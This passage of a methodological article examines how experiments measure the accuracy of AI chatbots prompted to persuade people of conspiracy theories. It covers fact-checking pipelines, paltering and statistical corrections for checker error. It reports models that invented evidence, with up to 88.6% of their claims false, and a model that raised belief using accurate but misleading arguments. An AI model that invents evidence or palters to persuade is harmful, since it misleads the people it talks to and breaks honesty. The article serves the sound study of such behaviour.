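| 2 | Standard GPT-4o | 814 | May invent evidence |
| 3 | Standard GPT-4o | 818 | Must use accurate, truthful arguments |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Grok 4 | 1,272 | May invent evidence |

People who had heard the case for a theory then talked to a second chatbot, which had the transcript and rebutted its false claims. On average, they ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start.

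### How the claims got their scores

GPT-5 mini first extracted the specific factual claims from each message, leaving out opinions, advice and rhetoric. It then sorted the claims into six categories and kept only concrete statements that evidence could confirm or refute. The other five categories included vague generalities, truisms and inferences. In the first three studies, conversations contained an average of 35 claims, of which 12 or 13 were checkable and relevant to the theory.

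The same model coded whether each claim supported or opposed the theory, and whether it stated the theory itself or offered evidence. Perplexity's Sonar Pro then searched the web and gave each claim an accuracy score. Claims scoring below 40 counted as false, a lower cut-off than in the UK study. The main results cover only claims that support the persuader's assigned side.

Dropping inferences makes sense for a fact-checker, because a statement like "this suggests that officials knew" is hard to look up. But misleading arguments often go wrong at the inference, and a procedure that drops inferences leaves that step unrated.

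The other choice is to count statements of the theory itself. Suppose two persuaders each make 13 claims, 12 of them true pieces of evidence and one a statement of their position. If the theory is false, 8% of the claims from the persuader promoting it are false, compared with 0% of its opponent's, although their evidence is equally accurate. The researchers had already coded which claims state the theory, so they could report those separately from the evidence.

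The methods section describes human checks of two other automated steps. One of the researchers hand-coded 150 of the social media posts that participants wrote in Study 4, and human coders agreed with the software 84% of the time on whether a persuader had actually argued its side. For the accuracy scores, the section cites only the earlier validation on news articles. The checker's error rates on conspiracy claims are therefore unknown, and they could easily differ between the two sides.

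### Accuracy by study and side

| Study | Average score, for the theory | Average score, against | False, for | False, against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0 | 77.2 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 67.5 | 87.0 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 85.6 | 89.9 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

Among pro-conspiracy claims, the instruction to be truthful cut the proportion of false ones to about a quarter of what it had been with the same model in Study 2.

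Study 4 produced much larger differences between persuaders. These are the results when the prompt told them to promote the theory:

| Persuader | Claims rated false | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6% | −14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | +16.1 |

GPT-5.2 mostly didn't follow the prompt. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%, so its 3.6% isn't comparable with the other figures. Among the three models that complied, the one with the fewest false claims raised belief the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result doesn't suggest that models persuade more by making more false claims.

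### Truthful arguments for false theories

The central result comes from Study 3, in which GPT-4o had to use accurate arguments. Its pro-conspiracy claims scored 85.6 on average, but it still raised belief by 4.6 points (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 6.6). The same model lowered belief by 11.0 points when it argued against a theory. Costello and colleagues label the whole study exploratory because they did not preregister it.

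The 4.6 points combine two very different kinds of conversation. In 14.8% of cases the persuader didn't advocate the theory, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing the other way, and belief fell by 14.4 points. If x is the average change in the other 85.2%, then:

0.852x − 0.148 × 14.4 ≈ 4.6

x ≈ 7.9

When GPT-4o did argue for the theory under the truthfulness rule in Study 3, it moved people by roughly eight points, which was 64% of its effect in Study 2, where it could make things up. The two studies recruited separately, and the people in Study 3 were about 11 years younger on average. But arguments against the theories worked equally well in both studies, so a large difference in persuadability is unlikely.

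Some of the remaining effect may still come from falsehoods. With 12 claims per conversation and 5.9% of them false, about half of the conversations would contain at least one false claim if these fell at random:

1 − 0.941¹² ≈ 0.52

Costello and colleagues therefore also looked at the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the highest average accuracy in each study. Belief rose in these conversations too, by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in Studies 1 to 3. This is useful evidence, but the conversations were selected by relative accuracy. In Study 1, where the overall average was 65, a conversation could be in the top quarter and still include several invented claims.

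Another possibility is that these conversations were accurate because the theories were true. The checker also rated the participants' theories, and scored 91% below 40 and only 2% at 60 or more. Even if every theory outside the 91% had ended up in the top quarter, about 64% of the theories there would still have been false. The researchers' explanation is that the persuader paltered, meaning it misled people with true statements, and this fits the numbers better than the alternatives do. The most direct test would be to repeat the analysis using only conversations with no false claims.

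### An argument made of true claims

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) includes the intention to mislead in its definition of paltering by language models. A reader cannot see intention in a transcript, but in these experiments it came from the prompt.

Suppose a fire destroyed Tarn Mill, a fictional factory, and an AI persuader writes this to convince people that the owner arranged it: "Four months before the fire, the owner doubled his insurance. The sprinklers were off that night. He was abroad. Police closed the case after nine days. Draw your own conclusions."

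| Claim | Accuracy score | What the message leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The owner doubled the insurance | 96 | The insurer required it of every mill it covered |
| The sprinklers were off | 94 | A contractor was replacing the pump, on a date set a year before |
| The owner was abroad | 97 | He goes to the same trade fair every year |
| Police closed the case after nine days | 95 | Investigators had traced the fire to a faulty motor |

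The message has an average score of 95.5. The extractor drops the last sentence because it isn't a checkable claim, and none of the extracted claims states that the owner burned down his mill.

A reader can reason quite sensibly from these facts and still go wrong. Say the reader starts with a 1% suspicion of the owner, or odds of 1 to 99, and thinks each fact is three times as likely if he planned the fire as if he didn't. Treating the four facts as independent multiplies the odds by 3⁴ = 81:

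1/99 × 81 = 81/99, a probability of 45%

With the missing information included, each of the first three facts is about equally likely whether or not the suspicion is true, and the fourth counts in the owner's favour. The probability that the suspicion is true should stay at 1% or fall.

### Why rating single claims can't detect it

If a message contains claims c₁ to cₙ and s(c) is the score for one claim, a claim-by-claim checker reports:

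accuracy = (1/n) Σ s(cᵢ)

This sum doesn't include facts that the persuader left out. A better search engine or a more capable model would make each score more accurate, but the Tarn Mill message would still score about 95.

Adding up the claims also ignores their order. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built a test of this in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*. They had GPT-4o mini split 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes into events, then write new versions with the events in the wrong order. In one original summary, a man is violent before his girlfriend leaves him and goes out with someone else. The reordered version makes it look as if he became violent because she went out with someone else.

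Evaluators then had to distinguish the correct summaries from the reordered ones, using the source text. FActScore, running on GPT-4o mini, had an AUC of 0.50, no better than guessing. Methods that rate whole sentences reached 0.52 to 0.57. GPT-4o mini did best when it rated the whole text at once, with an AUC of 0.64, though this fell to 0.59 when only a few events had been moved.

GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, so a current one would probably do better at reading the whole text. A better model would not fix the claim-by-claim method, which discards the order of events before the model rates anything. Zheng, Lapata and Pan's own checker also compares the order of events with the source, and it outperformed the other methods that split texts up by more than 8%. Comparing the order doesn't help with omission, because a checker can spot a reordered story from the text and its source,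 but nothing in the Tarn Mill message points to the faulty motor.

### How common is paltering?

Conversations about science and logic puzzles suggest that persuaders who are free to lie rarely engage in pure paltering, which is misleading people with true statements alone. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had language models and people argue for a right or wrong answer to questions such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. GPT-5.5 then tagged 3,563 conversations for false statements and technically true but misleading ones.

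Language models arguing for a wrong answer made false statements in 94% of conversations and misleading ones in 68%. Only 51 conversations in the whole set (1.4%) had misleading statements without false ones. In a study like this, an ordinary checker would flag nearly every misleading conversation just for the false statements it also contained.

That is reassuring for experiments in which the persuader may make things up, but less so for Study 3. It is hard to defend a wrong answer to a physics question without stating something false, but a persuader can argue for a famous conspiracy theory using decades of odd but genuine details. Telling the persuader to be truthful also removes the false claims that would have exposed the argument as misleading. A high accuracy score is therefore least informative about the whole argument when the persuader has been told to be accurate.

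Misleading statements may also help persuade people. Jones and colleagues found that the odds of success were about 1.5 times as high in conversations that contained them, after controlling for whether the answer was true and how confident the participant had been. The association disappeared when they looked only at the persuader's opening message, so it may partly reflect how persuaders respond to people who are already starting to agree.

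### Rating the conclusion

The simplest remedy is to rate the argument's conclusion as well as its claims. Costello and colleagues did this when they had the checker score each participant's theory, and they distinguish the "local" truth of single claims from the "global" truth of the conclusion. This takes little extra work in an experiment, because each conversation has only one conclusion and the researchers assign it. The Tarn Mill message would get two scores, 95 for its claims and perhaps 5 for its conclusion, and the gap between them would be a sign that the argument is misleading.

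Professional fact-checkers' labels already allow for true claims that mislead. PolitiFact's "Mostly False" applies to a statement with some truth in it that "ignores critical facts that would give a different impression", according to the definitions reprinted in *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025). Such labels seem to matter more for advocacy than for other political speech. Adair (2012), in *Half-truths fill the air*, reported that "Half True" made up 32% of PolitiFact's ratings of campaign advertisements but 22% of its national ratings overall. The two lowest ratings, "False" and "Pants on Fire", made up 18% for advertisements and 29% overall. PolitiFact chooses what to check, so these figures aren't estimates for all advertisements, but they suggest that counting only outright falsehoods can make advocacy look less misleading than it is.

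Many persuasion experiments test arguments for conclusions that evidence can't settle. For example, "The government should lift the two-child benefit cap" isn't true or false. Researchers could still rate the factual beliefs that the argument depends on, such as how many children the cap affects, but they would have to list these beliefs for each policy before seeing the conversations.

### Listing the missing context

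A checker can also search for facts that the persuader should have mentioned. *The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) presents TRACER, a system that compares a claim with the evidence, infers what the claim is meant to suggest, and estimates how much the omitted facts would change that. Adding it to existing fact-checking systems improved F1 for the "Half-True" label by 16 points in the best case. The test used single political claims, which are easier to check than a long conversation, but a gain of that size suggests that deliberately looking for omissions is worthwhile.

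Other systems differ mainly in how they represent missing information. The system in *Latent Causal Void* (2026) writes the missing fact as a sentence, which would suit a persuasion study because a person can then check whether it is true. *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting* (2024) describes a method that compares several articles about the same event to find important statements missing from one of them. In experiments with persuaders on both sides, each side's claims could similarly be used to find what the other may have left out. However, the 2024 method relies on software to detect similar sentences, and with a badly chosen similarity threshold it will report a fact as missing when the article states it in other words.

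Every argument leaves things out, so a list of omissions isn't enough to show that an argument is misleading. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) sorts omissions in news into eight types, including missing background, missing comparisons and missing viewpoints. One type, the simplification of complex issues, was more common in real news than in misinformation.

The list therefore needs a rule for deciding which omissions matter. Metropolitansky and Larson test single claims by checking whether added context changes the verdict, and the same test works for a conclusion. The faulty motor matters because telling a reader about it changes the rating of the whole argument, unlike the fact that Tarn Mill made cotton thread.

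### Testing what people infer

A third approach measures the false impression directly. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) does this for news previews that are factually correct but misleading, by comparing what readers understand from the preview with what they understand from the full context.

A persuasion study could do the same with two randomly chosen groups. One reads the persuader's message, and the other reads the message together with the facts it left out:

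misleading effect = average belief (message alone) − average belief (message with missing facts)

If people who read only the Tarn Mill message give the arson theory 40 out of 100, and people who also read the missing facts give it 8, the omissions account for 32 points. The readers' answers provide a measure of how serious the omissions are, so nobody has to judge that separately. Someone still has to choose which facts to add, and the groups of readers cost far more than another run of the checker, so the method is more practical for a few dozen conversations than for thousands.

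The corrective conversations in the conspiracy experiments come close to this design. But the second chatbot supplied facts and also argued against the theory, so the drop in belief reflects both the facts and the chatbot's persuasiveness.

### More judgement and more room for slant

The main objection to rating whole arguments is that people disagree about what is misleading. When two researchers on Jones and colleagues' team independently coded 140 conversations, their kappa was 0.36 for misleading statements and between 0.48 and 0.86 for every other category. The conversations were about questions with known answers, and the coders had helped write the categories, so agreement would probably be lower for arguments about immigration or taxes.

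A definition of omission helps, but raters can still disagree about what counts. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) defines the omission of relevant facts as leaving out what "a reasonable reader" would need to interpret the main claim fairly. A longer version of the definition adds historical context, exceptions to rules and how the data were collected. Its example is a report that a drug worked in clinical trials, which leaves out that the trial had 30 participants, lasted two weeks and was funded by the manufacturer. Two raters could easily agree that the report should mention the 30 participants but disagree about the funding.

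Asking a checker to look for omissions leaves room for political slant. Every argument leaves out some facts, and a rater who dislikes the conclusion will easily think of some it should have included. The checker in the American election experiment already marked down some messages for one-sidedness, and looking for omissions gives a checker more opportunities to do this.

The best protection is to apply the same procedure to both sides. Persuaders that argue against conspiracy theories also leave things out, such as the genuine oddities that made people suspicious, and a checker should list these. Researchers can also have the checker name each missing fact and cite a source, so that a politically balanced group can judge whether it is true and whether it matters. Publishing the results beside the ordinary accuracy scores is safer than merging the two, because a merged score of 60 could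 reflect either a false claim or a rater's opinion about emphasis.

### True details that a checker marks false

The opposite error is to mark a true detail false because it is used to support a discredited theory. A search for "Tarn Mill sprinklers switched off" might mainly return an article called "Five myths about the mill fire", which explains that the sprinklers were off for repairs. A careless checker would see the word "myths" and score the claim 15, although the article confirms it. *AI shows promise in the fight against fake news*, an article from the vaccine alliance Gavi, reports that models may similarly misread evidence when the context of a claim isn't clear.

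*Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) points out that a claim can be true without enough evidence to settle it. A checker that treats missing support as falsehood can therefore also reject obscure details that are true. This will penalise the pro-conspiracy side more, because conspiracy theories are full of small details about documents and witnesses, and the pages that discuss them are often unreliable or hostile to the theory.

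In Study 2, the checker rated 22.8% of claims for the theories false and 4.5% of claims against them. If the true figure was 4.5% on both sides, the checker must have rejected about 19% of the true claims that supported a theory:

(22.8 − 4.5) / (100 − 4.5) ≈ 0.19

Study 3 makes it unlikely that the checker rejected true details just because they supported a conspiracy theory. The persuader was promoting the same kinds of theories, and the checker marked only 5.9% of its supporting claims false. With such a bias, that figure should have been much higher. The comparison isn't perfect, because a persuader that must be truthful may choose better-documented details, but it suggests that most of the gap in Study 2 was real.

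The 88.6% for Gemini 3 Pro is harder to interpret. Study 3 showed that many accurate details can support such theories, so Gemini either ignored nearly all of them and made things up, as the prompt allowed, or used some that the checker wrongly rejected. Professional fact-checkers could find out which by rating 50 of its claims, each from a different conversation. If they also found about 89% false, the sampling error would be only about nine percentage points either way.

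A more general test is to give the checker true details from official records twice, once as neutral statements and once in the words of someone promoting the theory. The scores should be the same, and any drop in the second version measures how much the checker penalises a fact for being associated with the theory.

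## Correcting results for the checker's mistakes

Researchers can accurately estimate the share of claims that are true even when the checker rejects some true claims and passes some false ones, if they know how often it makes each mistake. Rogan and Gladen published the basic correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers, and it works the same way for claims.

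### The basic correction

Let p be the true share of false claims, Se the checker's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The checker marks a claim false either because the claim is false and the checker catches it, or because the claim is accurate and the checker wrongly rejects it. The share it reports, q, is therefore:

q = Se·p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

Solving for p gives the corrected share:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

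Suppose a checker with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 rates two persuaders:

| True share of false claims | False claims caught | Accurate claims rejected | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 9% | 17% |
| 20% | 16% | 8% | 24% |

Both persuaders look less accurate than they are, and the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 7. When the error rates are the same in both conditions, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by Se + Sp − 1, which is 0.7 here. The formula recovers the true figures, since (0.17 − 0.1) / 0.7 is 10% and (0.24 − 0.1) / 0.7 is 20%.

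This checker would report the correct share of false claims only if a third of all claims were false. If fewer were false, its false alarms would outnumber the false claims it missed, and the reported share would be too high. Most persuaders in the published experiments probably make false claims less than a third of the time.

The size of the correction depends heavily on the checker's error rates. The checker used by Hackenburg and colleagues rated 19% of all claims inaccurate. The true share would be 13% if the checker had a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, but 26% if it had a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.99.

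Researchers can't safely borrow error rates from another study. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot study, the checker rated only 4.3% of claims as not accurate. Using a specificity of 0.9 in the formula would put the true share of such claims at −8%, which is impossible. A checker that rejected only 4.3% of all claims can't have rejected 10% of the accurate ones, unless most claims were false and it missed nearly all of them.

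### Error rates that differ between conditions

Now suppose that two prompts both produce 10% false claims, but one of them leads the persuader to use obscure details that are hard to confirm. The checker's sensitivity is 0.8 for both prompts. Its specificity is 0.9 for the ordinary claims and 0.8 for the obscure ones:

ordinary: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 17%

obscure: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 26%

The checker's results show a nine-point gap that does not exist. This is differential error, and adding more conversations won't remove it.

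A correction based on pooled error rates widens the false gap between the two prompts. If the researchers validate the checker on a mixture of both prompts, its average specificity will be 0.85. The formula then gives about 3% for the ordinary prompt and 17% for the obscure one, so the false gap grows from 9 points to 14. This happens because dividing by Se + Sp − 1 enlarges any measured gap, whether or not it is real.

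In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but a judging model scored it 12.7 points lower than Qwen. Correcting both scores with one shared set of human labels widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 19 to 49 points. When Fiedler estimated the judge's error rates separately for each model, the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, too wide to show which model was better.

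The judge in that case was very poor. Its Se + Sp − 1, which is 0 for guessing, was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. But shared labels also failed on mathematics questions, where the judge did better and its error rates did not differ significantly between the two models. The models were almost equally accurate on these questions, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind. The lack of a significant difference in error rates is therefore not enough to justify pooling them.

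The pattern of errors can matter more than their number. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulated a drug trial with a true effect of 1.0 and three annotators who recorded side effects. The annotator who made random errors produced an estimate of 0.62. The one who undercounted side effects only in the treatment group produced 0.37, and the one who undercounted them only in the control group produced 1.43. The random annotator's estimate was closest to the true effect, despite that annotator scoring worse on standard accuracy measures.

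Accuracy scores from 0 to 100 have the same problem. If a checker scores one condition 2 points too high and the other 2 points too low, its average error is zero, but the difference between the conditions is off by 4 points. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) derives this result for regressions in general.

Persuasion prompts could easily cause such errors. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), prestige cues shifted models' annotations by 12 to 13 points. A prompt that encourages a persuader to cite well-known universities might similarly raise the persuader's accuracy scores without making its claims more accurate.

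### Prediction-powered inference

Researchers can also correct the checker's average directly, without first working out its sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a large set of machine predictions with a small random sample that people have labelled. For a checker, the simplest version is:

corrected share = checker's share for all claims − (checker's share in the sample − professionals' share in the sample)

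Suppose a persuader makes 20,000 claims and the checker marks 18% of them false. Professionals then rate 400 claims drawn at random:

| | Checker: false | Checker: accurate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals: false | 32 (8%) | 16 (4%) | 48 (12%) |
| Professionals: accurate | 40 (10%) | 312 (78%) | 352 (88%) |
| Total | 72 (18%) | 328 (82%) | 400 |

In the sample, the checker's share is 6 points too high, so the corrected share is 18% − 6% = 12%.

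The professionals' ratings alone give an estimate of 12%. The other 19,600 machine ratings can make this estimate more precise, because they show whether the 400 claims happened to include more or fewer doubtful ones than usual. But the simple version of the correction gives the checker full weight, and this checker is so noisy that the 95% interval widens from ±3.2 points with the human ratings alone to ±3.6 points.

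The remedy is to give the checker less weight:

corrected share = professionals' share in the sample + λ × (checker's share for all claims − checker's share in the sample)

When λ is 1, this is the simple version, and when λ is 0, it ignores the checker. With many more machine ratings than human ones, the best value is the covariance between the two sets of verdicts divided by the variance of the checker's verdicts:

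λ = (0.08 − 0.18 × 0.12) / (0.18 × 0.82) ≈ 0.40

*PPI++* (2023) describes a method that chooses this weight from the data. The table compares the approaches. Its last column shows what the estimate would be if the checker had marked 20% of all claims false but still marked 18% of those in the sample false.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval | Estimate if the checker marks 20% false |
|---|---|---|---|
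| Checker alone | 18.0% | ±0.5 | 20.0% |
| Professionals alone | 12.0% | ±3.2 | 12.0% |
| Simple prediction-powered inference | 12.0% | ±3.6 | 14.0% |
| Weighted version | 12.0% | ±2.8 | 12.8% |
| Sensitivity and specificity formula | 12.0% | ±6.0 | 15.6% |

The checker alone has by far the narrowest interval, and it is wrong by six points.

The formula does worst among the corrections because it divides by Se + Sp − 1, which is only 0.55 in this sample. Its standard error is:

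SE = √[ q(1 − q)/N + p²·Se(1 − Se)/m<sub>f</sub> + (1 − p)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m<sub>a</sub> ] / (Se + Sp − 1)

Here N is the number of claims the checker rated, and m<sub>f</sub> and m<sub>a</sub> are the numbers that professionals rated false and accurate. Most of the uncertainty in this example comes from the specificity, because accurate claims are so common that a small error in estimating how often the checker rejects them greatly changes the corrected result.

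Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the formula still works when the share of false claims in the human-rated sample differs from the share in the study, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Ordinary prediction-powered inference becomes biased in that situation. This is the formula's one advantage, and it is rarely worth the loss of precision for a study that can draw a random sample of its own claims.

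### How many human ratings the checker replaces

With the best weight and a very large number of machine ratings, n human ratings are worth:

n / (1 − r²)

Here r is the correlation between the checker's verdicts and the professionals'. In the example r is about 0.47, so the 400 human ratings are as informative as about 512 would be without the checker, an increase of 28%. Rating another million claims by machine would hardly change that figure.

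In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that no unbiased method can do better than this correction when both sets of verdicts are yes or no and the sample is random. They also prove that a judge can at most halve the number of human ratings needed for the same precision if it is right no more often than the model it judges. The example meets that condition, because the persuader is right 88% of the time and the checker agrees with the professionals 86% of the time.

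High agreement with the professionals doesn't guarantee any saving. In this example, a checker that passed every claim would agree with them 88% of the time, more often than the real checker does, but its ratings would add no information.

The gain may be larger for average accuracy scores, which the same method can correct without a cut-off. By the earlier rough estimate, the UK study's checker probably gave ratings that correlated with professionals' ratings at about 0.73 on ordinary messages. At that correlation, adding the machine ratings would make each human rating as informative as about 2.1 human ratings alone.

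The formula saves human work only if the checker is even better. Under the conditions that Lee, Zeng and colleagues derive, if 10% of a persuader's claims are false, the checker's sensitivity and specificity must both reach about 93%. Otherwise, estimating the share of false claims directly from the same human ratings works better. They compared seven judging models with these conditions. None was good enough on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, but one was good enough on an easier benchmark.

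### Design-based supervised learning

Researchers may want some claims, such as those the checker rejected, to have a higher chance of a human rating than others. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) introduces design-based supervised learning, which allows this as long as each claim's chance is known and none is zero.

Take the same 20,000 claims, of which the checker rejected 3,600 and passed 16,400. The professionals rate 200 from each group and find 89 false claims among those rejected and 10 among those passed. Simply pooling the ratings would give 99 false claims out of 400, or 25%, which is about twice the true share. Each rejected claim had a 1 in 18 chance of selection and each passed claim had a 1 in 82 chance, so the correct estimate is:

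(89 × 18 + 10 × 82) / 20,000 ≈ 12%

Design-based supervised learning adds a prediction for every claim. A statistical model learns from the human-rated claims to predict whether a claim is false, using the checker's score and other information such as the topic. To avoid overfitting, the predictions for each group of claims come from a model trained on the other groups. Each claim then receives a corrected value:

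corrected value = g + (R/π)(y − g)

In this formula, g is the predicted probability that the claim is false, π is the claim's chance of selection, and R is 1 if a professional rated it and 0 otherwise. The professional's verdict, y, is 1 for false and 0 for accurate.

Suppose a rejected claim has a predicted probability of 0.4 of being false. If nobody rates it, its value stays at 0.4. If a professional rates it, its value becomes 0.4 + 18 × 0.6 = 11.2 if they find it false, or 0.4 − 18 × 0.4 = −6.8 if they find it accurate. These values make no sense for a single claim, but they average out to the right share because each rated claim also represents 17 others.

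Researchers can then use the corrected values in an ordinary regression, with the persuader, prompt and topic as explanatory variables. The estimates are unbiased in large samples even if the checker is badly biased, although a better checker makes them more precise. The correction can matter a lot even when the checker is accurate. In one of Egami and colleagues' simulations, uncorrected labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time.

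The correction requires every claim to have some chance of selection, which rules it out for most of the UK study. All 198 messages in the study's validation sample came from one version of GPT-4o, so claims by GPT-4.5 or Grok-3 could not be selected. Extending the correction to those models would mean assuming that the checker makes the same mistakes on their claims as on GPT-4o's.

### Do the corrections work in practice?

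In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how often models' labels lead social scientists to the wrong conclusion. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even with the best models, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong, because the labels showed an effect that didn't exist, hid a real one or reversed its direction. For some models, the rate was above 65% on certain tasks, including one on factuality.

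Design-based supervised learning and a related method greatly reduced false positives, but they increased the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing human and model labels. Analysing 1,000 human labels without the model's gave the lowest overall error rate, about 20%.

The theory that a well-weighted checker never makes an estimate less precise applies to large samples, so that result need not contradict it. With only 100 human labels, perhaps ten of them marking a false claim, the researchers have to estimate the weight itself from very little data. Fiedler's biology case also shows that weighting doesn't make up for a bad judge. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

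The models that Baumann and colleagues tested, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are also well behind current ones, and most of the tasks involved labelling texts rather than searching for evidence. A modern checker should do better. Still, a persuasion study should report both the corrected estimate and the estimate from its human ratings alone. If the two differ by much more than chance would explain, there is probably an error in the sample or the calculation.

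All of these corrections also assume that the professionals' ratings are correct. Suppose 10% of claims are false, and the professionals catch 90% of those but wrongly reject 5% of the accurate ones. They will mark 13.5% of claims false, so even a perfect correction of the checker's results will give 13.5% instead of 10%. If the professionals and the checker rely on the same misleading page, the resulting errors won't show up in either the raw or the corrected figure. The corrections also can't restore claims that the extractor missed.

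### Drawing the validation sample

Researchers should draw the sample at random from the study's own claims, within every condition they plan to compare. To test whether an information prompt lowers accuracy, they need one sample for that prompt and another for its comparison prompt. A study with 19 persuaders and eight prompts has too many combinations to sample each one, so it should choose the few comparisons that support its main conclusions. The checker's model, prompt and search settings must be the same for the sample as for the rest of the claims.

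Ideally, each claim should come from a different conversation. Otherwise the sample provides less information, by a factor called the design effect:

D = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of claims per conversation, and the ICC is the share of the variation that comes from differences between conversations. If the ICC is 0.1, then 400 claims from 40 conversations are equivalent to only about 210 independent claims. The loss can be much larger when the groups are big. *AMEL* (2026), a study of bias in models' judgements, has 8,387 scores for only 63 items, which the same formula shows are equivalent to about 870 independent scores.

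The professionals should not see the checker's score or explanation, because people tend to accept a chatbot's verdict even when it is wrong. They also should not know which condition a claim came from, so researchers can remove the persuader's name, mix claims from different conditions and give every rater some from each. This can hide which prompt or model produced a claim, but not always which side the claim supports.

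At least two professionals should rate each claim independently, using the same wording and date the checker was given, before they discuss their disagreements. Researchers should keep the original ratings as well as the agreed ones, so they can measure how closely the professionals agree.

The professionals should also rate some whole messages, listing any checkable claims that the extractor missed and recording whether true claims add up to a misleading impression. If the study reports a share of false claims, it still needs ratings of individual claims.

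Raters need a "cannot tell" option, and researchers should not drop the claims that receive it without saying so. If professionals mark 48 of 400 claims false and can't decide on another 30, the share of false claims is between 12% and 19.5%. When one condition has many more undecided claims than another, those claims also make the comparison between the two conditions uncertain.

The sample size depends on the difference the study needs to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true shares p₁ and p₂, each condition needs roughly this many human-rated claims:

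n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] × (1 − r²) × D / (p₁ − p₂)²

The table gives the result for shares of 5% and 10%, with one claim per conversation so that D is 1:

| Correlation between checker and professionals | Human-rated claims per condition |
|---|---|
| 0 (no useful checker) | 430 |
| 0.47 | 340 |
| 0.7 | 220 |
| 0.9 | 80 |

With a correlation of 0.47, having two professionals rate both conditions at $7.50 per claim would cost about $10,000. A pilot of 100 claims per condition can give an initial estimate of the correlation, but a rough one if only five or ten of the claims are false. It is safer to plan for a correlation lower than the pilot estimate.

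*The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) proposed combining human participants with model predictions of their behaviour. *Causal Inference in Experiments with Mixed-Subjects Designs* (2026) is an R package that estimates treatment effects in such studies. It includes prediction-powered inference and can calculate how to divide a budget between human and machine data. The same mathematics should apply when the human data are fact-checkers' ratings, provided that the analysis accounts for some claims coming from the same conversation.

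### What a paper should report

None of the three large persuasion projects appears to have applied these corrections to its accuracy results. *Large Language Models* (2024), a guide for economists, advises researchers to collect validation data and model the errors, and not to use a language model for measurement if they can't. This advice is reasonable for a comparison between conditions, where a modest difference in error rates can produce the entire result, but it is too strict for a rough statement such as "most of the persuader's claims were accurate".

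Fiedler and Baumann and colleagues both give reporting guidelines for work that relies on models' ratings. Adapted to persuasion studies, and with the points above added, a paper should include:

- the raw result, the result from human ratings alone and the corrected result, with the name of the correction
- a table for each condition that counts how often the checker and the professionals marked claims false or accurate
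- sensitivity and specificity in each condition, with confidence intervals, and the difference between conditions
- how the researchers drew the sample, including each claim's chance of selection and the number of conversations it covers
- who the raters were, what information they could see, how often they agreed and how they settled disagreements
- the number of "cannot tell" ratings in each condition, and the range of results they allow
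- what the confidence intervals account for, such as the choice of claims, the limited number of human ratings and variation between runs of the checker
- the checker's exact model, prompt, search service, cut-off and dates of use, along with every other version the researchers tried

Researchers can get almost any result by trying enough versions of the analysis. By choosing among 18 models and a handful of prompts, Baumann and colleagues could produce a statistically significant effect for 94% of the hypotheses with no true effect. Researchers should therefore choose and preregister the checker, the cut-off and the correction before they see how the conditions differ.
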